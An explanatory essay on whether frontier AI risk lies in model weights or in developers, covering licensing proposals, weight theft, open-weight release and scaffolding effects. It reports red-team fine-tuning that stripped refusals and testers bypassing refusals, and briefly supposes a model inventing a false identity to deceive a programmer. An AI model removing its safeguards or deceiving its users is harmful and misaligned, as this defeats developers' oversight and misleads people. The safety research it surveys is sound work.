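# Whether frontier AI risk lies in the model or in the company that develops it

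## What it means to say where a risk lies

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Many researchers and officials worry that these models could help people carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could act on their own in ways that nobody manages to stop. They agree much less about where the risk lies. Some locate it in the trained model, which people can copy, steal and alter. Others locate it in the company, which continues to decide how to train, test, guard and use its models. Lawmakers who take the first view are more likely to favour inspecting models, and those who take the second to favour supervising companies.

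### From training to release

A model is a very long calculation. The software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them layer by layer with stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly so that the output comes closer to what the developer wants. They then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, yet they fit on a few ordinary hard drives. A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original, given the code to run it and enough computing power.

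The developer is the organization that trains the model and decides how to test, guard and use it. It chooses the data and the methods but may not own the computers. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco worked on GPT-4 using a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 graphics processors, according to Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023). Training at this scale can take several months. Developers commonly save a copy partway through to check progress, according to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), so a thief could take usable weights well before the model is finished.

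Testing comes next, and overlaps with training. The developer's staff and invited outsiders look for dangerous abilities and try to get around the model's safeguards, the measures that limit what it does or who can use it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that his company had spent "well over six months" testing GPT-4 after training ended. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides which outsiders can test the model, how much they see and what happens if they find a problem.

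A company's employees often use a model before its public release. Such use inside the company, whether or not a release follows, is called internal deployment. Engineers usually surround the model with scaffolding, which is the software, tools and memory that let it run commands and carry out long tasks. Anderljung and colleagues point out that internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. They add that a company might never release a model, and instead use it to create intellectual property that the company sells by other means.

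Developers release models in two ways. In a hosted release, the weights stay on guarded servers, and customers send text in and get text back. Control can then be divided among several companies. OpenAI trained GPT-4, Microsoft hosts it and adds its own safety systems, and other companies write the applications that people use. OpenAI and Microsoft can still watch for abuse, add a filter or cut off a customer. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model without the developer's filters, or change it by fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can do much the same things with them, but the developer never agreed to it and may not know.

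### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk is the chance and severity of harm, given the hazard and how people can be exposed to it. A deep garden swimming pool is a hazard because a small child could drown in it. It poses very little risk behind a locked fence on a street where no children live, but the same pool would pose a great deal of risk beside a nursery school with the gate open.

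Much the same is true of a model that can, for example, find flaws in software. Anderljung and colleagues write that "risk is often contextual", and they give two reasons that don't depend on the model itself. First, the risk depends on what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little. Second, the same capability becomes less dangerous as society gets better at coping with it. The risk from a fixed set of weights can therefore rise or fall over time.

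This does not make the hazard unimportant. Nobody drowns in an empty pool, however careless the owner is about the gate.

### Three things that "lies in" can mean

"The risk lies in X" can mean that X causes the harm, that X carries the danger from place to place, or that X is where people can best control it. In malaria, these are three different things. A parasite causes the fever, a mosquito carries the parasite, and much of the progress against the disease has come from nets hung over beds. A useful answer to where the risk of malaria lies therefore depends on why someone is asking.

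Suppose a criminal group steals a developer's weights, fine-tunes the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The causes include the group's decision to attack, as well as the developer's choice to train a model that was good at hacking and its failure to secure the weights. The dangerous capability was in the weights, so the group acquired it by stealing them. Before the theft, the best place to control the risk was probably the developer's security. Afterwards, it might be the data center where the group rents computing power, or the hospital's defences, and the developer may have no further role.

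Much of the argument about where frontier AI risk lies comes from people answering different questions. When Microsoft warned that it is "currently trivial to move model weights across borders", it was describing what carries the risk. Someone can accept that point and still blame a company for letting the weights out, or think that the company is the best place to intervene. People disagree about where the risk lies only if they use the phrase in the same sense.

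### Two views and a way to test them

The strongest version of the artifact view is that the risk lies in the weights, because once training has given them a dangerous capability, anyone with a copy and the means to run it has that capability too, whatever the developer intended. The organization view, at its strongest, places the risk in the developer's conduct. How much harm any weights can do depends, on this view, on decisions about training, testing, security, access and internal use, many of which the developer makes before a finished model exists or after its release. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly write of risks that come from a developer's activities "considered as a whole".

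The artifact view, that the risk lies in the model, and the organization view, that it lies in the company, both sound right, but two comparisons can help in choosing between them. The first holds the model's weights fixed and varies what the developer does, such as how strong its security is, whether the model has internet access, and whether it is open to everyone or only to vetted customers. The second holds the developer's arrangements fixed and swaps in a much more or much less capable model. If the risk changes a lot in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second, that favors the organization view. The reverse pattern favors the artifact view.

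It could well change in both cases. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, and each is the chance of a serious incident in one year.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Stronger model | 1% | 20% |

Carelessness adds 0.1 percentage points with the weaker model and 19 with the stronger one. Likewise, switching to the stronger model adds 0.9 points at the careful company and 19.8 at the careless one. Going from the safest cell to the worst raises the chance by 19.9 points, but the two changes made separately would account for only 1.0 of them. The other 18.9 appear only when a strong model and a careless developer are combined, and there is no fact about how many of those points belong to either. If the real world looks like this table, a single comparison can mislead badly. For example, a study that tries different safeguards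 on a weak model will find that they barely matter, and someone could wrongly cite it as evidence against safeguards in general.

The test also needs a rule for what counts as part of the model and what counts as part of the developer's arrangements. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and leaving dangerous material out of its training data are the developer's decisions, but they work by changing the weights, so they count as changes to the model. Security, access rules, monitoring, scaffolding and classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) count as the developer's arrangements. The line is a little artificial, since the developer chose everything on both sides of it. A person who cares mainly about who is to blame may think the test gives the developer too little credit, or too little blame, for the model itself.

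The test measures how the size of the risk depends on each factor, so it bears most directly on cause. It gives less guidance about carriage and control because it assumes that someone can still set the developer's arrangements, and the developer can no longer do so for a copy of the model that has been stolen or openly released.

### Approving a model and licensing a firm

Under per-model approval, a company may not release or use a model until an authority has cleared it. Drugs are regulated this way, since a drug company has to get each new drug through testing before selling it. Under firm licensing, a company may not develop frontier models without a license, which it keeps only under continuing supervision. Banks similarly need authorization to operate and can lose it.

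Governments can also do both at once. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in a Lawfare essay also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, give the example of aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, and other rules govern who may fly it and how to maintain it, since a bad crew can still crash a sound aircraft.

A regulatory trigger, the fact that brings someone under a rule, is separate from what the rule requires. Many proposals use a compute threshold as the trigger, meaning a set amount of calculation used to train a model. California's frontier AI law, as the law firm A&O Shearman describes it, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The first trigger is a property of the model and the second is a property of the company, but the company has to comply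 in both cases. A law could also select companies by their size and require them to submit every model for inspection.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Altman proposed licensing frontier AI when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Asked what he would do if he were in charge, he called for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits, as Tech Policy Press records. That amounts to both licensing the firm and approving the model. Altman never separated the two, and when Senator Lindsey Graham suggested a license whose loss could put a company out of business, he agreed that an agency should have that power. Later in the hearing, he said he wanted the scheme for the much more powerful systems he expected, not for what models could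 do at the time. Fortune (2025) described his proposal as an agency for licensing and auditing AI models, and did not mention licensing companies.

The other two witnesses were Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus asked for a safety review before any wide deployment, like the one for new drugs, which is close to pure per-model approval. He also asked for an agency that could recall products. Montgomery preferred rules on particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

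Microsoft endorsed Altman's call the following week and added much of the detail. A company would need a license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model, and would have to give notice of large training runs, assess risks, allow outside testing before release and keep monitoring afterwards. This again covers both firm and model, since the duties govern the company's conduct but a particular model triggers them. Microsoft, which runs data centers itself, also wanted to license the operators of the data centers where such models run, a group that the artifact and organization views barely cover. It acknowledged that training compute was an imperfect trigger and unlikely to last, so it proposed that governments start with compute and move to a measure of capabilities.

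In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, similar to drug approval, and possibly another to develop one. The deployment license would depend on an assessment of the model, while the development license would depend on facts about the company, such as its security against theft, its register of safety incidents and its risk assessments before new training runs. They left the legal form open, writing in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity". They also thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and might be too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023.

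In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, more clearly favored licensing companies rather than models. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as reproduced in AGORA, would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To keep their licenses, companies would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. They would also have to register information about their models, but the framework does not require the body to approve each model before release. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, discussed the framework as a proposal to license companies.

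Congress enacted none of this. In April 2024, four senators proposed a mixture, in which developers would receive tiered licenses based on how their models performed in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, as *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. In May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate again, alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and both urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript*. Lawmakers introduced new bills on federal oversight in 2026, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

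## The case that the danger is in the weights

The best argument for the artifact view is about what happens once a copy of a model leaves its developer's hands. It runs as follows:

1. The weights hold the expensive part of a model's capability.
2. Copying them costs almost nothing, and nobody can reliably undo it.
3. Anyone who has a copy can remove the model's safeguards.
4. Therefore the hazard remains, however much the developer changes its conduct.

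The argument is mostly about misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, discuss the misuse and accidents that open release makes more likely. They leave out the risk of people losing control of a model because they know of no substantial evidence that open release adds to it. The argument therefore doesn't address the worry that a model might act on its own inside the company that trained it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models and so has an obvious interest in open release.

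### What a thief does not have to pay for

Developers pay for most of a model's capability before anyone uses it. This is one of the main reasons *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the policy research organization RAND, concentrates on weights. The report cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. For the price of training GPT-4, someone who already had the weights could have produced more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words.

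Those figures are old, but running a model is still cheap. In a July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight Chinese models. AISI thinks the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though neither model completed it.

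The weights are the expensive part of a model, but a thief needs more than a copy of them to use it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, though RAND thought a thief might be able to work this out from the weights. Running the model takes hardware and, for the largest models, skilled people. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

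### Copying a trillion numbers

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the weights and some similar numbers fixed by training. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would send the whole model in about 2.3 hours.

The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. RAND pointed out that terabytes of weights are easier to guard than a description of the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. A thief who sent only 1 megabit a second to avoid attention would need 97 days to get Mistral Large 4 out, and the developer might notice in that time. The thief would then need at least eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, to hold the model. But eight fit in one server, and many companies rent out such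 servers.

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional", since a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker has no reason to install it.

If a gang keeps a stolen copy on one server, the police could in principle find the server and wipe it, whereas they have no hope of wiping a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But this would work only if the developer had discovered the theft and the gang had made no other copies.

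### How well developers guard the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior or security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, such as exploiting unpatched flaws or logging in with stolen credentials. For most methods, they required evidence that someone had used them successfully in a real attack on some digital system. They accepted a few on expert testimony, either because most experts who commented thought them likely soon or because several vouched for undisclosed uses.

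The RAND report sorts attackers into five classes, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and proposes five security levels. According to SecurityWeek, RAND thought current methods were unlikely to secure future models that must interact with the internet. That is a problem for developers, since they make most of their money by putting models online.

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak led to a known catastrophe, but both models were far weaker than today's.

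There is little evidence on how much security has improved since then. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), says the lower security levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That is a guess, and it covers only the levels designed for weaker attackers. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses. An ordinary criminal would probably struggle to steal the best models, but it is much less clear that a determined state would.

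### Removing the safeguards

OpenAI ran an unusually direct test of what an attacker could do with a copy of a model's weights. Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests. They then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking, and did not release the resulting weights.

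The refusals were easy to remove. Tuning cut the refusal rate to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. New abilities were much harder to add. In OpenAI's biology tests, the tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found the two about equal on average in its tests. In hacking, any improvement was within the margin of error, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

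OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the tuned model fell short of "High" capability. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This fits the artifact view fairly well. Millions of dollars' worth of further training removed the safeguards but changed the model's capability little. Someone buying a stolen model should care a lot about how capable it is and very little about whether it refuses requests.

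OpenAI's reassuring finding that an attacker could not push an open model past o3 is, however, weak evidence about the open models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 141 for gpt-oss-120b and about 147 for o3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152, though its uncertainty range overlaps with o3's. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach dangerous levels.

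With some recent models, an attacker has few safeguards to remove. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals without changing the weights. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards, so users can also damage them by accident.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. This is only limited reassurance, because once one person removes the safeguards and shares the altered model, anyone can download it.

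### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If a developer could make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, the third premise would fail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the most promising attempt. The researchers tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than training it to withhold that knowledge.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over as many as 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered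 models resisted the attack far longer and showed no visible loss of ability in other subjects.

The study had important limits. The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice and similar biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could also use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues supplied one, so an attacker with a good library or search engine can get around part of the protection. Filtering is also better suited to withholding facts than skills. It is hard to see how a developer would keep a model from learning to hack while making it excellent at writing software.

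In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the result using the same models. They found that a preparatory change that took little compute and left a model's answers the same could greatly alter how fast it learned the missing material. The table shows each model's average score over three runs, after 293 updates. The held-out questions were not used for training in the attack.

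| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change eliminated the filtered model's advantage on the questions used in the attack. On the held-out questions, which are a better sign of real knowledge, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. There were only three runs, and their results varied by several points, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. That seems a bit stronger than their held-out scores support, and their attack was much shorter than the one O'Brien and colleagues used. But they show that slow recovery in one test doesn't guarantee slow recovery against an attacker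 who prepares the model differently.

Even if filtering succeeded completely, much of the artifact view would still hold. The developer would have made the copy safer by changing what the weights contain, as one would expect if the hazard is in the weights. It would mean only that some weights are much less hazardous than others of similar general ability.

### How soon open models catch up

Nobody needs to steal a capability that open-weight models will soon have. Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by measuring how much earlier the closed models reached the same score.

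| Published | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026, AISI | Hacking, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's lower figure comes from a set of 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organizations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened since July.

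These numbers all depend on how the testers run the models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that Epoch AI and the US government's testers use simple, standardized software around each model, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

When the frontier is moving quickly, a model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best closed models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On the 32-step simulated company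 network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5.

Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI report that its safeguards did not stop it from trying, whereas the testers had to switch off the closed models' safeguards to make a fair comparison. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not prove that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, gives a more practical example from another study, by Ament, Edelman and colleagues. They used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

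The lag also suggests that stealing the best closed model would give a criminal a lead of perhaps four to seven months over people who wait for an open model to match it. That lead could be extremely valuable to someone planning an attack, especially just after a big jump in capability, and defenders could lose time they had counted on to fix their systems. But if open models keep catching up at this rate, good security at the leading companies mainly delays the spread of a capability.

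### Whether theft is the developer's fault

Supporters of the organization view can object that theft is a failure by the developer. If the company had controlled access properly, there would be no stolen copy to worry about, so the theft argument seems to be about the company.

There is a lot to this, but security is only half of the calculation. In the simplest model, the expected harm from theft is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm that the thief can do with what they take:

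expected harm = P(theft) × harm if stolen

Better security makes theft less likely, but the harm from a theft depends largely on the capability in the weights. Suppose a gang gets into a company through a server that someone forgot to update. If the gang takes gpt-oss, it gets a file that anyone can download for free. If the same mistake lets it take a closed model that can break into targets no open model can, it gains a new and dangerous capability.

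Because the two factors multiply, halving either one halves the expected harm. A company's security can make a large difference, as the objection says, but the weights matter just as much. The objection is weaker against the strongest attackers. If no available defense would keep out a determined state, the company's security can't explain much of the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one. The company's decisions to train such a model and to connect it to the internet would still matter.

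Once the gang has a copy of the weights, the company can fix the server but can't undo the theft. Revoking the company's license would not affect the gang either.

### Getting the capability without the weights

A capability can spread even when the weights stay where they are, which is a more awkward problem for the artifact view. In distillation, for example, people train a new model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can look for customers who seem to be doing this and cut them off, but it can't stop the practice altogether because it sells those answers.

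It isn't clear how much capability distillation transfers. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on successful solutions to hacking exercises produced by a forerunner of o3, and its performance did not improve. They used few exercises, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively, so this is weak evidence about large-scale distillation. The Decoder, a news site, has suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind the American models at exploiting software flaws. If this conjecture is right, a model trained on another's answers may pick up some abilities much better than others, and the original weights would still be worth stealing.

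The other route is rediscovery, where a second group works out how to train a similar model, perhaps with help from leaked ideas. In its 2026 follow-up, RAND calls such ideas algorithmic insights and lists 44 ways an outsider might obtain them. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. But someone who has only the ideas must still pay for a training run, which someone with the weights can skip.

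Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and that training gpt-oss-120b, two and a half years later, took about 4.9 × 10^24. The newer model used less than a quarter of the computation and scored about 15 points higher on the capabilities index. A thief who stole GPT-4 in 2023 would have had a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. By August 2025, the stolen copy would have been worth very little, because anyone could download a better model.

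The premise that the weights hold the expensive part is true of each model when it is new, but becomes less true every year. A defender of the artifact view could reply that the danger lies in any weights with the capability, whoever trained them, rather than in one particular file. This version fits the evidence better but is harder to act on. A company can lock up a file, but keeping a capability out of circulation requires every group that could train such a model to refrain from doing so or guard its own copy. Anyone who hopes to contain the danger by improving a single developer's conduct faces the same difficulty.

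## Whether a model can be dangerous or safe on its own

According to the argument about theft, the danger moves with the weights. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

### What the model can't see

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to get them to open something harmful. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached, as many ordinary work emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. A developer that wanted its model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse ordinary work emails too.

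They argue much the same about biological weapons. In their view, information on how to create pathogens was already easy to find online. The hard parts were getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions a user would need to ask would be about ordinary synthetic biology. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing later.

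Put as premises, the argument is:

1. Whether a request is misuse often depends on facts outside the conversation.
2. The person making the request decides which of those facts the model gets.
3. The model must therefore help both the honest user and the attacker, or refuse both.
4. Refusing both costs honest users too much.
5. Therefore defenses against misuse must mostly lie outside the model.

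The outside defenses against phishing are email scanners and lists of known harmful websites. The argument would hold even if attackers could not trick a model or remove its refusals by fine-tuning, because the phisher never asks for anything that a developer would want the model to refuse.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally assess a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can push a frail resident. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Some standards let engineers assess a part without knowing its final use, but the paper reports that this is difficult in practice. Assessing an electric car motor this way meant analyzing every possible arrangement of motors and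 wheels, which was more complex than analyzing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### When refusing everyone is cheap

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the requester's intent, so a model needs no context to refuse. They originally gave nonconsensual sexual images as another example, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still think it's worthwhile for developers to block all requests for nude images.

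This correction weakens their general claim more than they seem to notice. The first three premises are true of nude images, yet refusing works because the fourth is false. A model that won't produce any nudes is still useful for almost everything else. So whether refusing works depends largely on how much honest users lose when the model refuses everyone. They would lose an enormous amount if it refused to write emails, but much less if it refused to give detailed advice on making a virus spread more easily, since few people have a legitimate need for that advice. However, a developer that refused such advice would still be answering ordinary biology questions.

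Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill, and he considers blanket statements that rule out either the model or its surroundings unhelpful.

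This is a modest claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since they say that aligning models is not useless. The two sides also mean slightly different things by "model property." O'Keefe calls safety a model property when the model is a good place to intervene, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about whether anyone can judge safety by looking at the model alone. Adding a lane-departure alarm to a car, for example, makes it safer even though the danger comes from the driver's drowsiness.

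Later work at OpenAI gives O'Keefe some support. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, accept that training a model to refuse according to the user's apparent intent is brittle, because users can hide their intent. They propose training that focuses on whether the answer is safe. If a user asks a biology question that could serve good or bad ends, the model can answer in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail, without guessing who is asking. This works when a general answer is enough for most honest users, but it doesn't help with the phishing email, whose wording is innocent.

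### Capability, propensity and harm

People who call a model dangerous may mean its capability, its propensity or the harm it does. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. Harm is what happens to people as a result. A locksmith can open most front doors but hardly ever opens one without permission, so the neighbors have little to fear. If the locksmith starts robbing houses, the propensity has changed but the skill is the same. How much the neighbors lose then depends on what they keep at home and whether they have an alarm.

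The argument that safety is not a model property is strongest for harm, because nobody can work out from a model's weights how many people a phishing campaign will defraud. The argument is much weaker for capability. A model that can't write working code won't write a new computer virus in any setting. If it can write working code, anyone who wants that ability and has the means to run the model can use it. Even the phishing example depends on capability, since it assumes the model is good at writing emails.

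The argument also counts more against calling a model safe than against calling it dangerous. A model is safe on its own only if it would do no serious harm in any realistic setting. This is plausible for weak models, and McDermid and colleagues list it, under the name "inability", among the arguments people now use to show that a model is safe. For a very capable model, the claim is almost impossible to defend, because one realistic setting in which the model does serious harm refutes it. One such setting is also enough to call the model dangerous on its own. The danger is still relative to that setting, but if many people could easily create it, calling the model itself dangerous is only slightly inaccurate.

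The argument from hidden context hardly applies to propensity. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, where an attacker keeps the relevant facts from the model. When a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, there may be no such attacker. If it invents a false identity to deceive a programmer, for example, the deception is in its output.

Some of their factual judgments are also out of date. In 2024, they judged that open models posed little marginal risk in finding software flaws, meaning little risk beyond what people could already do. That is harder to believe now that researchers have used an open-weight model to build cheap attacks on Firefox. Measuring marginal risk is still sound, but the result changes as models improve.

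### The same weights in different settings

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September 2026. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as calling them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable's safeguards block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research, according to TechSpot, and Mythos has fewer of these restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic described the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June.

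Selling the two versions to different people would make little sense if the weights alone determined how dangerous a model is. Vetting also supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model lacked. Anthropic can check whether a person asking about a software flaw works for a bank's security team, which the model can't do.

However, the pair doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce harm. Anthropic varies the customers along with the safeguards, presumably so that one makes up for the other. If both versions caused equally little harm, an observer couldn't tell whether the safeguards or the vetting was responsible. Stealing the weights could also erase the difference between the products, to the extent that the extra safeguards are separate from the weights. The split also didn't keep Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled both versions worldwide after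 a US government order, as tbreak notes.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an AI has to work out the rules by playing, offers a cleaner comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffolding and 99.9% with scaffolding that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. The better result also cost less, at $18,817 instead of about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second scaffolding when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI had already found that two such settings tripled the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

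It is easy to attribute too much of a model's score on the same benchmark to its weights. Many reports, including one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard scaffolding and Astra had not. When both used the standard scaffolding, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. Changing Astra's scaffolding added another 37 points.

A defender of the artifact view can reply that the second arrangement only revealed an ability the weights already had. This reply has some merit, since no scaffolding would get a perfect score out of a model from 2020. Whoever holds the weights can also write their own scaffolding, so the developer alone does not control it. But the reply implies that a test score is only a lower limit on what the weights can do, and in this case the limit was too low by more than a third of the scale. The games also don't measure propensity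 or harm, and a similar change might matter less in hacking or biology.

Computing power also affects how well a model can hack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens the model may use on each task.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
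|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier at the time of the study | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

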